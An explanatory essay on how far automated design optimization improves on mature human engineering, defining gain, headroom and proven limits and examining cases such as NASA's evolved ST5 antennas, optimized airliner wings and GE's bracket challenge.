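# How much headroom automated design optimization finds in mature engineering

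## What design headroom is and how a search can measure it

Automated design optimization uses a computer program to choose the features of an engineered object in order to minimize or maximize a measured quantity. The object might be an antenna, an aircraft wing, a chip layout or a piece of software, and the quantity might be its weight, power consumption or running time. Often the program starts from a rough first attempt, which almost any competent search will improve. Searches are more informative when they start from a design that skilled people have already worked on for years, because they then test whether a lot or a little improvement remains to be found.

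Design headroom is the gap between the best existing human design and the best possible one, for a given objective (the quantity to minimize or maximize), set of constraints and technology. It is usually impossible to measure directly, because nobody knows the best possible design. But a search can give a lower bound on the headroom, and a proof can give an upper bound.

### Headroom, gain and limit

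Suppose designers want to minimize some quantity. Let h be its value in the best human design, which is the baseline for judging the optimizer's result, and let f be its value in the design that the search found. Let b be its value in the best possible design, which is usually unknown, and let L be a limit that someone has proved or calculated no design can beat. The Carnot efficiency, which caps the work that any heat engine can extract between two temperatures, is a familiar limit on a quantity that engineers want to maximize.

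Dividing each difference by the baseline cost gives three fractions:

- the headroom, H = (h − b)/h
- the gain, G = (h − f)/h
- the ceiling on headroom, U = (h − L)/h

Suppose the search improved on the baseline, so that f is smaller than h. No design costs less than the best possible one, so b ≤ f, and no design beats the limit, so L ≤ b. The four costs therefore stand in the order L ≤ b ≤ f < h. Subtracting each of them from h reverses the order, and dividing by h changes nothing, which leaves G ≤ H ≤ U. (If the search failed to improve on the baseline, G is zero or negative. The inequality still holds, but it is useless, since headroom cannot be negative anyway.)

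Suppose a part weighs 100 grams, a search finds a version that does the same job at 95 grams, and someone proves that no version under 80 grams can work. Then G is 5% and U is 20%, so the headroom is between 5% and 20%. A longer search might find a 90-gram version, which would raise G to 10%. A sharper proof might raise the weight limit from 80 to 88 grams, which would lower U to 12%. These results would narrow the range without changing the headroom itself.

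A search usually finds a gain but no limit, which leaves the upper end of the headroom unknown. *Computational Bounds For Photonic Design* (Angeris, Vučković and Boyd, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a made-up number. A search returns a design with an objective value of 13.1, where lower is better. The search alone cannot show whether another design could reach 10 or 5. If a separate calculation proves that no design goes below 12.5, then neither value is possible, and the design in hand is within 5% of the best possible. *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (2020) calls such a bound a "certificate of optimality" when it is close to the design's own value. When the bound is far from that value, either the design is poor or the proof is weak, so a large U is not by itself evidence of large headroom.

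Finding a good design and proving that it is good can also take very different amounts of work. *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* (2026) describes a solver that lays out standard cells, the small circuit blocks from which engineers assemble chips. In one run, the solver found its best layout within the first 672 seconds, then spent another 13,062 seconds, about nineteen times as long, only tightening the bound. Someone watching only the layouts could not have told during those last three and a half hours whether the search was stuck or finished.

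The inequality holds only if all four numbers belong to the same problem. If the program may use a wall thinner than the factory can make, f can drop below b and the gain will overstate the headroom. A weak baseline has a similar effect. Heiser's *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, a list of faults he finds when reviewing computer systems papers, describes a paper that improves performance by 22% over an old baseline after another paper had already improved it by 20%. The newer paper advances the state of the art by only about 2%. Reporting the full 22% as a search's gain would include progress that people had already made, and that gain may well be larger than the headroom that remained.

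### Mature designs and one-off designs

How much a gain reveals about engineering in general depends on how hard people had already tried to improve the design. A design is mature when skilled people have worked on it long and repeatedly for the same purpose. Vincenti (1993), in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, calls the work that typically leads to such a design "normal design". The engineer knows from the outset how the device works and what features it usually has. Before the jet, a designer of aircraft engines took for granted a four-stroke piston engine that burned gasoline, with cylinders arranged radially for air cooling and in straight banks for liquid cooling. The remaining problem, often very demanding, was to cut weight and fuel consumption or to raise power. Vincenti calls the work of the turbojet's inventors "radical design". They could take very little for granted,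 and they aimed for an engine that worked well enough to justify more development.

Headroom has to be defined for a stated technology. Even if the last piston engines had no headroom left, the turbojet could still have overtaken them, because it was a different technology with its own headroom.

A design can be immature even when the technology behind it is mature. Vincenti, following the historian Edward Constant, describes normal technology as both improving an accepted tradition and applying it under new or more stringent conditions. Engineers who improve the tradition work on much the same product as their predecessors, so improvements accumulate. Engineers who apply it under new conditions may draw on a century of knowledge and still produce something nobody has attempted before. Wire antennas are an old technology, for example, but an antenna for one particular spacecraft may be the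 work of a small team on a short schedule. If a program beats that antenna, the result shows what the team left undone in the time it had, but it is much weaker evidence about what a whole profession leaves undone over decades.

A design can be more or less mature, and how mature it is depends on the objective. Several generations of engineers may have refined a bracket to be cheap to make and hardly considered its weight. A program that then cuts the weight by a third has improved on a design that was mature for cost but had hardly been optimized for weight.

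### Better designs and quicker designers

A design gain is an improvement in the product, such as a lighter part or a faster program. An effort gain means that people get a design of the same quality sooner or with less labour. Announcements tend to mix the two. Google DeepMind (2025) reported both in one passage about AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs with language models. The design gain was a 23% speed-up of a kernel (a small, heavily used routine) in the company's Gemini models, and the effort gain was a drop in the engineering time for such work from weeks to days. Both are the company's own figures. Google DeepMind (2026) said that AlphaEvolve had found more efficient cache replacement policies (the rules for what to drop from fast memory) in two days, where earlier work had taken months. The time saved is an effort gain and doesn't show whether the new policies run better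 than the old ones.

G includes only the design gain. An effort gain doesn't change the headroom, though it may matter a great deal commercially. A firm with enough experts to optimize ten routines a year might be able to optimize a thousand once each takes an afternoon of computer time. It would then find many design gains, but mostly over baselines that no expert had worked on.

### How the optimizers work

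An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of designs. In each round it scores them all, discards the worse ones and makes new ones from the survivors by changing them randomly or combining parts of two. It needs only a score for each design, so it can handle designs with no smooth settings to adjust, such as a wire with an arbitrary number of bends. However, it requires a large number of trials, and most of them produce nothing useful.

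Gradient methods need more information and use it more efficiently. The program calculates how a small change to each adjustable number in the design would affect the objective, then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that helps. In the photonic problems that Angeris and colleagues treat, the aim is to shape an electromagnetic field, and the adjustable numbers are the refractive indices of the material in each cell of a grid. There can be tens of thousands of them. The adjoint method calculates the effect of changing each one from roughly one extra solution of the physics equations, which makes problems of this size practical. But gradient methods are local, so they stop where no small change helps, even though a quite different design may be better.

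Simulated annealing tries random changes to a single design, such as swapping two blocks on a chip. The program accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that worsens the design's score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that it lowers during the run. It accepts a change that worsens the score by one unit 37% of the time when T is 1, but only about once in 22,000 tries when T is 0.1. The search can therefore escape a poor region early in the run, and by the end it accepts almost nothing except improvements.

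Reinforcement learning treats design as a sequence of decisions, such as where to put the first block, then the next. A neural network makes the decisions, and the program computes a reward from the finished design. Training adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely. In principle, the network can apply what it learned on earlier designs to a new one, whereas plain annealing and evolutionary runs start from scratch each time.

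Language models came into this work mainly as a source of variations for an evolutionary search over programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The system draws earlier programs from a database and prompts language models to modify them, so the edits are closer to what a programmer might try than random mutations would be. It then compiles and scores the results, and puts only correct, high-ranking programs back into the database. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, the evolved programs are mostly search procedures themselves. The evaluator runs each one for a fixed time and scores the best construction it finds. The model calls, which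 take a lot of compute, are therefore used to devise a search strategy, and code that takes much less compute does the searching.

All of these methods find better designs, but establishing the limit on how much a design can improve takes a separate proof or calculation. In every case a person has chosen the objective, so the program improves whatever the score measures, which may not be what the engineers care about.

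### Reading percentages

Reports of gains in computing use percentages of either speed or time, and the two are not interchangeable. Under the reading in *Performance*, a short online note about this wording, "30% faster" means 1.30 times the baseline's speed. The job then takes 1/1.30, or 0.77, of the old time, which is 23% less. "30% less time" is a bigger improvement because the job takes 0.70 of the old time, so it runs at 1/0.70, or 1.43, times the old speed. In general, increasing speed by a fraction s reduces the time by a fraction s/(1 + s), and reducing the time by a fraction t increases speed by a fraction t/(1 − t).

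Not everyone uses the words this way. A table in Millsap's *How to Make Things Faster* (2023) uses "% faster" for the share of time saved, so a cut from 60 seconds to 20 is "66.7% faster". Under the other convention it would be 200% faster. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up could therefore mean either 19% or 23% less time. The safest course is to find the two raw times and divide the time saved by the old time. Heiser insists on this denominator, by which going from 60 seconds to 45 is a 25% improvement. Dividing by the new time gives 33%.

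For running times, G is the share of the baseline's time that the search saved. G can't exceed 100%, and near that limit a small difference in G means a large difference in speed. A cut from 60 seconds to 1 saves 98.3% of the time and makes the job sixty times as fast. When G is small, the percentage of time saved is close to the percentage gain in speed. If the part that weighed 100 were instead a program that took 100 seconds, a headroom between 5% and 20% would mean that the best possible program runs between 1.05 and 1.25 times as fast.

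Measurements of design headroom bear on an old argument about artificial intelligence. I. J. Good reasoned in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that a machine far above human intelligence could design better machines than people can. How much better depends partly on how much room human engineers have left. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, while *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts human brains well short of what physics allows. Mature designs are one place where people can measure the remaining room for improvement.

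## Evolved spacecraft antennas and whether the human design was mature

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission to study the Earth's magnetosphere and test new hardware. Each carried a short, crookedly bent wire antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary algorithm. A contractor had also designed an antenna for ST5 by conventional methods, so the evolved design can be compared directly with one by professional engineers, though the engineers' design was not necessarily mature.

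### What the antenna had to do

According to *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003), the antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, a wide band for one small antenna. It had to radiate circularly polarized waves, in which the electric field rotates as the wave travels. Its beam also had to be wide, with a gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from its axis.

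Antenna gain (as distinct from an optimizer's gain) is the ratio of the power an antenna sends in one direction to the power an ideal antenna would send there if it spread the same input evenly in all directions. In dBic, the ideal antenna is circularly polarized, 0 means equal power, and every additional 3 dB roughly doubles the ratio.

Another requirement limited how much power the antenna reflected back towards the transmitter, measured by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR). At a VSWR of 1 no power is reflected, and at a VSWR of S the reflected share is ((S − 1)/(S + 1))². The limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency, which correspond to reflections of about 0.8% and 4%. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm in diameter.

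NASA also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain to the sides, rising to 4 dBic at 90° from the axis. The mission managers were willing to accept an antenna closer to this pattern, and the contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, aimed for it with a quadrifilar helix, four wires that wind around a common axis. The helix did not strictly meet the written requirement, but the managers found it acceptable.

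### Evolving a bent wire

The evolutionary team, based at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked independently of the contractor. They decided in advance, from experience with wire antennas, that theirs would have four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next. The team wrote two evolutionary algorithms to design one arm, which the computer then copied three times.

The first did not let the arms branch. It described an arm by the three coordinates of each point along the wire, so an arm with four straight segments took 12 numbers. It kept a population of 50 designs and carried half of them over to the next generation. If g is the antenna gain in a given direction, the score was

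F = Σ (3 − g)²,

where the sum covers both frequencies and every sampled direction in the required range with g below 3 dBic. The algorithm looked for the lowest F. Reflected power did not enter the score.

The second algorithm evolved a small drawing program instead of a list of coordinates. One command adds a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and three others turn the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. For example, "turn 30° about the vertical axis, then go forward 1 cm" draws a one-segment arm from the end of a 4 mm feed wire. The commands form a tree, and the wire splits wherever the tree does. The score did not reward short programs, and the winning one contained runs of up to a dozen turns where two would have been enough.

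This algorithm multiplied three penalties together. The first rose with the VSWR but was constant below 1.1. The second added up the shortfalls in gain below 0.5 dBic, a threshold set half a decibel above the requirement to allow for errors in the simulation. The third rose with the number of directions in which the gain was not above zero. The team also simulated each design several times with small random errors in the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score, so that designs that worked only when built perfectly would score badly.

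The program evaluated every candidate with NEC4, a standard electromagnetic simulator. Simulating the whole satellite each time would have taken too long, so the program modeled the antenna on an infinite metal plane. The team then checked good designs on a plate the size and shape of the satellite's top.

Lohn and colleagues built the best antenna from each algorithm. In a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the branching antenna met the gain requirement, but its VSWR was slightly too high. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once properly matched.

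### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the first evolved antenna was going through flight qualification, NASA changed the launch vehicle and moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from its axis. A symmetrical four-armed antenna radiates nothing along its axis, so evolving that form further could not have met the new requirement.

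The engineers therefore switched to a single arm without branches, which had been hard to make precisely enough. They also rewrote the score to set a separate target for each angle from the axis and, because the satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, to penalize antenna gain that varied as it turned. These changes led to two new antennas, one of which flew. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) report in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that they evolved and prototyped both within a month of the change.

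This quick redesign saved effort. The evolutionary team estimated that the original antenna had also taken less work than the helix, at about three person-months to design and build a prototype against about five. The redesign still relied on people to recognize why the old form had failed, choose a new one and decide what to reward in the scoring.

### How much better the evolved antenna was

The figures that writers on AI have cited come from a 2006 conference paper by Linden, Hornby and colleagues. Each satellite carried two antennas, one on top and one underneath, so the team measured pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. They reported an efficiency of 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas.

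The paper does not define "efficiency", and its figures poorly fit the usual meaning, which is the share of an antenna's input power that it radiates. If each helix radiated 38% of its power and each evolved antenna 93%, a mixed pair sharing the power equally would radiate 65.5%, well short of the 80% reported. The surrounding passage is about the overall pattern of the two antennas and the range of angles with high gain, so the percentages may instead describe coverage, meaning the share of directions in which a pair reaches some minimum gain. An evolved antenna could then fill gaps that a second helix would leave, which would explain why replacing one helix helped so much.

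If that reading is right, the choice of minimum and of directions matters a lot. The contractor had optimized the helix for high gain at 75° to 90° from the axis, while the evolutionary team wanted an even pattern over a wider range, which a coverage measure would favour. It is also unclear which orbit's requirements the comparison used. The paper describes no redesign of the helix for the lower orbit, so the helix may have done worse partly because its designers had not been asked to meet that orbit's requirements.

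The published patterns also show only two of the three pairings, a pair of helices and a helix with an evolved antenna. They omit the pair of evolved antennas, and the evolved antenna in the mixed pair is not the model that flew.

The team's assessment of its first two evolved antennas changed over the years. In 2004, *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* described both as "comparable in performance" to the contractor's antenna. Lohn, Hornby and Linden repeated this in an award entry the same year, and added that the contractor's antenna had not met the mission requirements while theirs had. That is accurate for the written requirements, but it omits that the managers were willing to accept the other pattern. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) still called the performance comparable. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of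 an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, however, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) wrote that both antennas "outperformed" the contractor's. Neither abstract gives a measurement that explains the change.

The evidence that the evolved antenna worked well is much stronger than the evidence that it was two and a half times as good as the helix. It met the pattern requirement, gave even coverage and needed no phasing circuit, the electronics that feed a helix's four wires in the right sequence. The satellites probably never flew the arrangement that scored 93%. The 2008 abstract mentions three copies of the evolved antenna, one for each satellite, and Langdon's online bibliography of genetic programming notes that NASA also flew traditional helices. This matches the mixed pair, which scored 80%.

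### Whether the helix was mature

The quadrifilar helix was an established type of antenna, and this contractor had won the job over several competitors. Its engineers also had antenna design software. So the baseline was competent professional work in a mature technology.

This particular helix was not a mature design. One laboratory designed it in about five person-months to meet one mission's unusual combination of requirements. Once the managers had accepted it, the laboratory had little reason to keep working on it, as tends to happen when engineers are asked to meet a specification.

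The evolutionary team had much the same goal, an antenna that met the requirements. They did not try to compare their algorithms with each other or with other search methods. Neither side looked for the best possible antenna or calculated a physical limit, so the difference between the two designs gives only a lower bound on how much the contractor's design could have been improved. Even that bound is uncertain, because nobody knows what the percentages measured.

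Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers would probably not have produced the evolved antenna's shape. If so, another five months of adjusting the helix might never have led to it, and the missed improvement would lie in a kind of antenna that engineers were not exploring by hand. This is plausible, since it is hard to intuit how an irregular wire with a single feed will radiate. But the engineers on the evolutionary side chose the wire form, drawing on work with evolved wire antennas dating back to the 1990s, so their advantage came partly from human experience with a different kind of antenna.

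ST5 is better evidence about custom antennas than about antenna engineering as a whole. If engineers usually have a few months for a job and stop when the customer is satisfied, similar gains may be possible on many other custom antennas, even if the most heavily refined designs have little room for improvement.

### The Mars Odyssey redesign

Before ST5, some of the same people had tried to improve another quadrifilar helix, which the Mars Odyssey spacecraft carried for communicating with landers and rovers. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Quadrifilar Helical and Yagi-Uda Antennas*, Lohn, Kraus and colleagues kept the helical form and let the program vary its height, top and bottom diameters, number of turns, wire thickness and number of wire segments.

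The evolutionary algorithm used two populations, one of antennas and one of targets for antenna gain, VSWR and volume. An antenna scored points for meeting difficult targets, and a target scored the most points when exactly one antenna could meet it. The targets therefore became harder as the antennas improved. The simulation included a rough model of a large aluminium fuel tank beside the antenna, whereas the original designers had assumed the antenna stood in free space with a small ground plane.

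The paper reports improvements in average antenna gain of 93% at 400 MHz and 48% at 438 MHz. These percentages are ratios of decibel values, which are logarithms. Converting the differences into power gives much smaller improvements:

| Frequency | Evolved helix | Model of the original | Difference | Reported improvement | Increase in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MHz | 3.77 dB | 1.95 dB | 1.82 dB | 93% | 52% |
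| 438 MHz | 2.82 dB | 1.90 dB | 0.92 dB | 48% | 24% |

A percentage improvement calculated from decibels depends on where the scale starts. If the original had averaged 0.1 dB, the same 1.82 dB increase would have been a 1,820% improvement, though power would still have risen by 52%.

The evolved helix also had about a quarter of the volume, roughly 6 × 6 × 16 cm against 10 × 10 × 25 cm. But all these results came from simulation, and only one of five runs beat the benchmark. The benchmark was a model of the Odyssey antenna based on incomplete data, and its VSWR ranged from about 77 to 104. By the formula above, it would have reflected at least 95% of the power sent to it. A working spacecraft antenna is very unlikely to reflect that much, so the model was probably inaccurate or left out the circuit that matches the antenna to the transmitter.

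The evolved design had a VSWR between about 5 and 20, while the specification allowed no more than 2. It was not a usable replacement, so its simulated improvement is not a lower bound on the headroom in the real antenna. The finding that the fuel tank offered an opportunity for improvement is more credible. The original designers had not optimized for the tank, so even a flight-qualified helix was immature in that respect.

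The same paper covers the Yagi-Uda antenna, the row of parallel rods familiar from rooftops, which dates from 1926. The program's best design had at least 7.8% more gain than an earlier design for the same task. That percentage is again a ratio of decibels, and the difference of 0.81 dB amounts to about 20% more power. The Yagi-Uda was a mature type of antenna, but the earlier design had also come from an evolutionary algorithm, so the comparison doesn't measure what human engineers had missed.

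### Later antennas for satellites

After ST5, the Ames team evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned NASA satellite that would relay signals from other spacecraft and carry an array of 46 such elements. Linden and colleagues chose a Yagi with crossed rods and used the search to set the sizes and spacings. About 150 evolutionary runs supplied starting points for two rounds of hill climbing, which makes small random changes and keeps the ones that help. If every run and both rounds of hill climbing went to the maximum lengths the team set, they simulated about 25 million antennas in total.

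Most of the 23 finalists came close to the specification, and one exceeded it. The original plan called for two kinds of element, one for receiving only and one for both transmitting and receiving, but this design could do both jobs. The team built it, and measurements largely agreed with the simulation. However, they had compared it with the specification, not with a human design. No settled human design existed to serve as a mature baseline, because engineers were still trying quite different conventional forms for this kind of array. Friedrich's *Antennas Prove Feasibility Of Future Space Arrays* lists a helix, a short backfire antenna and a corrugated horn among the prototypes for a next-generation version.

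Evolved antennas flew again in 2013, when NASA launched LADEE, a spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere. All three of its radio antennas were evolved. *Comm for Small Sats* (Kuroda, Allard and colleagues, 2014) adds that the solar observatory IRIS carried a variant, and that Carnegie Mellon University and the company X-5 Systems were commercializing the process.

Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System*, claim 65% more downlink coverage and a 44% cost saving for LADEE, compared with the conventional antennas that NASA had considered. "Coverage" is a more informative label than "efficiency". But NASA did not choose the conventional antennas, so they had probably received less work for this mission than the custom design that replaced them.

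The abstract also states that the antennas performed above expectations. Kuroda and colleagues confirm that the communication system worked reliably throughout the mission, with large margins. They attribute those margins partly to cautious planning and partly to the ground stations, which had 34-metre dishes instead of the 18-metre ones the design assumed. The larger dish collects about 3.6 times as much power, so the strong signal is little evidence of how well the spacecraft's antennas performed.

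### Machine-designed radio chips

More recent work has moved from wires to the metal patterns on radio chips. Engineers normally start from a familiar template, such as a coil or a transformer, and adjust its dimensions. In a pixelated design, a program divides the area into small squares and selects which to fill with metal. A 16 × 16 grid has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible patterns.

In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues use neural networks to find such structures within minutes. They argue that this makes possible designs that engineers could not previously reach. Other groups have extended the approach to amplifiers. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a silicon-germanium power amplifier for 30 to 94 GHz, and *End-to-End Neural Modeling of EM Response and Design Performance* (2026) cites a 2025 amplifier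 for 15 to 22 GHz whose metal structures were designed with machine assistance.

A working amplifier shows that a program can produce usable hardware. To show an improvement, the amplifier has to outperform a human design that uses the same chip technology and meets the same requirements for power, bandwidth and area. Published amplifiers often differ in several of these at once, so a record in one may have required a worse result in another.

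*Alpha-RF* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, for filters that pass some radio frequencies and block others. A neural network predicts how a layout will behave, and reinforcement learning trains a second program to improve it. The paper describes the resulting filters as "comparable or superior" to those of experienced engineers, and reports that design time fell from hours to seconds. Matching those engineers is useful for routine work. But although filters are an old technology, the human designs in this comparison took only hours, so they are a far less mature baseline than even the ST5 helix, which took five months.

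## Topology optimization and how much of a design is free to change

The change of orbit forced the ST5 team to abandon the four-armed form it had fixed before the search. An optimizer's design freedom is the set of features it may change. Structural engineers classify their methods by this freedom, so their field is a good place to study how much it matters.

In sizing, the program adjusts dimensions such as the thickness of a plate without changing the layout. In shape optimization, it moves boundaries, such as the contour of a wing. In topology optimization, it determines point by point where there should be material, so it can add holes and struts that weren't in the original drawing. The configuration is a still larger choice, such as whether an airliner has a separate body and wings or merges them into one surface.

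Making more of a design free to change can increase the headroom but can't reduce it, because every design that was available before is still available. A search may still find a smaller gain, because it has far more designs to look through.

### Sizing an airliner's structure

Even sizing can be a very large problem. CompositesWorld's *Topology optimization* describes how Airbus sized parts of its A350 airliner. One model of the wingbox, the load-carrying core of the wing, had up to 3,000 variables, including the thickness and fibre direction of the composite layers. It also had 300,000 constraints on buckling, strength and manufacturing. The forward fuselage model had 14,000 variables and more than a million constraints, and the engineers had to break it into smaller problems.

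Each constraint describes a way a lighter structure might fail or be impossible to build. Research models of wings include far fewer constraints, so optimization programs can make changes to them that an aircraft manufacturer could not use.

### Reshaping a wing

The Common Research Model is an airliner shape, about the size of a Boeing 777, that NASA developed for testing airflow software. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (Lyu, Kenway and Martins, 2015) describes an attempt to reduce the drag of its wing. An optimization program could move 720 control points up or down, and used the adjoint method to calculate how each one affected the drag. The wing's outline, seen from above, stayed fixed. The new wing had to produce the same lift, enclose at least the same volume and stay within a limit on how strongly it pitched the nose down.

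At one cruising condition, drag fell 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts (one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001). The new wing had no shock wave on its upper surface, and its lift was spread along the span so that the drag caused by lift was close to the theoretical minimum.

Part of this saving was unusable. The rules allowed the wing to shrink to a quarter of its original thickness at any point, as long as the total volume didn't fall. The program thinned the outer wing drastically and made up the volume near the root. Another group's optimizer did the same on this benchmark. Lyu and colleagues point out that such a thin tip would need a much heavier structure. When they prohibited any thinning, drag rose by five counts, about 30% of the saving.

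The program had also sharpened the leading edge, which added no drag at the one condition it was optimizing for but would make the airflow prone to separate from the wing at others. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran another optimization for the average drag at five conditions, with the lift varying by 10% and the Mach number by 0.01 around cruise. Drag at the original condition rose by only about two counts, leaving a reduction of about 7.5%, and performance at the other conditions improved significantly. They made the two corrections separately, and on a coarser grid than the one that gave the 8.5% reduction. If the penalties add up, about ten of the seventeen counts saved remain, or 5%.

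These percentages refer to the wing alone. To estimate range, Lyu and colleagues add 100 counts of drag for the fuselage, tail and engine housings, which lowers the drag reduction from 8.5% to 5.6%. They measure range as the Mach number times lift divided by drag. The highest value of this measure rose by only 4%, from 13.90 to 14.46, and the five-condition wing reached 14.47. The original wing performed best at a slightly lower speed and higher lift than the test condition, so some of the 8.5% came from testing it away from its best point.

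The baseline also had more room for improvement than a production wing would. Experienced aerodynamicists designed it, but for use with a fuselage that the benchmark removes. They also included some unusual features to interest researchers and protect intellectual property.

Kenway and Martins (2016), in *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing*, found much the same with 768 variables. Optimizing for one flight condition cut drag there by 8.1% but gave poor performance at others, which optimizing for several conditions fixed. Real wings also have to avoid buffet, the shaking caused by separated airflow. In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, the same two researchers warn that optimized wings remain susceptible to it. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2015), in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of the Common Research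 Model Wing-Body-Tail Configuration*, argue that the wing should be optimized together with the body and tail, because the whole aircraft has to balance in flight.

Lyu and colleagues also tested design freedom by repeating the search with fewer control points. The best wing had 5.4 counts more drag with 18 points than with 720, but only 0.6 counts more with 192, so points beyond 192 added little. In another test, the program started from three randomly distorted wings and ended each time within about 0.1 counts of the same drag. Together, the tests suggest, but don't prove, that the program had found almost all the improvement available within this outline, these constraints and this model of the air.

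### How the density method works

Shape optimization can't make a hole in a solid part. The density method, a common form of topology optimization, can. An engineer marks out the space that the part may occupy, the points where something holds it and the loads it must carry, then divides the space into small cells. Each cell e has a density ρₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The program looks for the densities that minimize

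c = fᵀu,

subject to K(ρ)u = f and Σ vₑρₑ ≤ V.

Here f lists the forces on the part and u the displacements they cause. K is the stiffness matrix, which the program assembles from the stiffness of every cell. The objective c is the compliance, the sum of each force times the displacement at the point where it acts. A stiff part moves little, so its compliance is low. The last condition limits the total material to V, where vₑ is the volume of a cell.

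Intermediate densities let the program use gradients, but no factory can make a cell of metal that is 40% present. The method therefore makes such cells a bad bargain. It calculates the stiffness of each cell as

E(ρₑ) = ε + ρₑᵖ(E₀ − ε),

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and p is usually 3. The tiny number ε keeps the equations solvable where cells are empty. A half-dense cell uses half the material but has only about an eighth of the stiffness. Two half-dense cells side by side supply a quarter of the stiffness of one solid cell and one empty one, for the same amount of material, so the densities tend to move towards 0 or 1.

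The program usually starts with the material spread evenly. It solves K(ρ)u = f for the displacements, then calculates how much each cell affects the compliance:

∂c/∂ρₑ = −pρₑᵖ⁻¹(E₀ − ε)uₑᵀk₀uₑ.

The vector uₑ contains the displacements of the cell's corners, and k₀ is the stiffness matrix of a cell with E = 1. Their product is large where the cell deforms a lot. The minus sign means that adding material never makes the part less stiff. For compliance, this calculation doesn't need the one extra solution that the adjoint method normally requires.

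Next, a filter averages the results over neighbouring cells, which prevents checkerboard patterns and very thin struts. The program then updates the densities. One common rule multiplies each density by the square root of −(∂c/∂ρₑ)/(λvₑ) and limits how far it can move in one step. The program chooses λ so that the total material stays at V. Cells where extra material would add a lot of stiffness become denser, and the others lose material. The program repeats the cycle until the densities barely change, and an engineer turns the result into a smooth, manufacturable part.

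In this formulation, the engineer chooses the weight and the program finds the stiffest layout at that weight. If the engineer sets V to 70% of the old part's volume, the new part will always be 30% lighter, which is a gain only if it still does everything the old part did.

### A solid beam and an I-beam

The bending stiffness of a rectangular beam is proportional to its width times the cube of its depth. If an optimizer keeps only the top and bottom tenths of a solid beam, the beam retains 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of its stiffness with 20% of the material. (This ignores the thin web that has to join the two strips.) Making the strips 2.05 times as wide restores the original stiffness with 41% of the original material, a saving of 59%.

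The result is essentially an I-beam, and it saves almost nothing compared with the I-beams engineers already use. A reported saving of 59% over a solid beam could therefore be accurate even if the program had only reproduced a standard product.

The saving also depends on whether the beam can be made wider. If it has to stay inside the original rectangle, no material can be removed at equal stiffness, because every cell is already solid and removing any of them makes the beam more flexible. A lighter version is then acceptable only if the original was stiffer than it needed to be.

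### Single parts

In 2013 GE held a public contest to redesign a titanium bracket for a jet engine. *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge* (Carter, Erno and colleagues) explains that entries had to fit within the space the original bracket occupied and carry four specified loads without bending permanently. Almost 700 people entered. GE printed ten finalists in titanium and loaded them in a test machine, where the top three showed no measurable permanent deformation. According to GE (2013), the winner weighed 327 grams, 84% less than the original's 2,033. Carter and colleagues give a rounder figure of 80%.

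This gain is large and is backed by physical tests, but the baseline design was not mature in terms of weight. GE's designers knew the bracket could be lighter when they chose it. It supports the engine's cover during servicing and does nothing while the engine runs, so its weight had probably received little attention. Additive Manufacturing's *GE Contest Winner* reports that the contest moved the part from machining to 3D printing, so the manufacturing method changed along with the design.

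Arie Kurniawan, an Indonesian engineer who ran a small design firm with his brother, came up with the winning idea himself rather than getting it from a computer. He said the H-beam, a close relative of the I-beam, had inspired him. Before the contest, GE's own designers had used optimization software to predict its outcome, but Carter and colleagues don't give the prediction.

The winning bracket lay entirely within the outline of the original. If both were made of the same titanium alloy, the new one must have flexed more under the same load, for the same reason as the beam in its rectangle. GE had asked for a lighter bracket that preserved properties such as stiffness, but the judges checked for permanent deformation. Most of the 84% weight saving therefore came from giving up strength and stiffness that the four loads did not require. The judges also rejected several promising entries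 because they extended beyond the original outline, although they thought some would have fitted on the engine.

The saving is tiny relative to the whole engine. Carter and colleagues put it at 1.7 kg for GE's LEAP engine, which is 0.03% of the weight of the larger GEnx (12,800 pounds, or about 5,800 kg).

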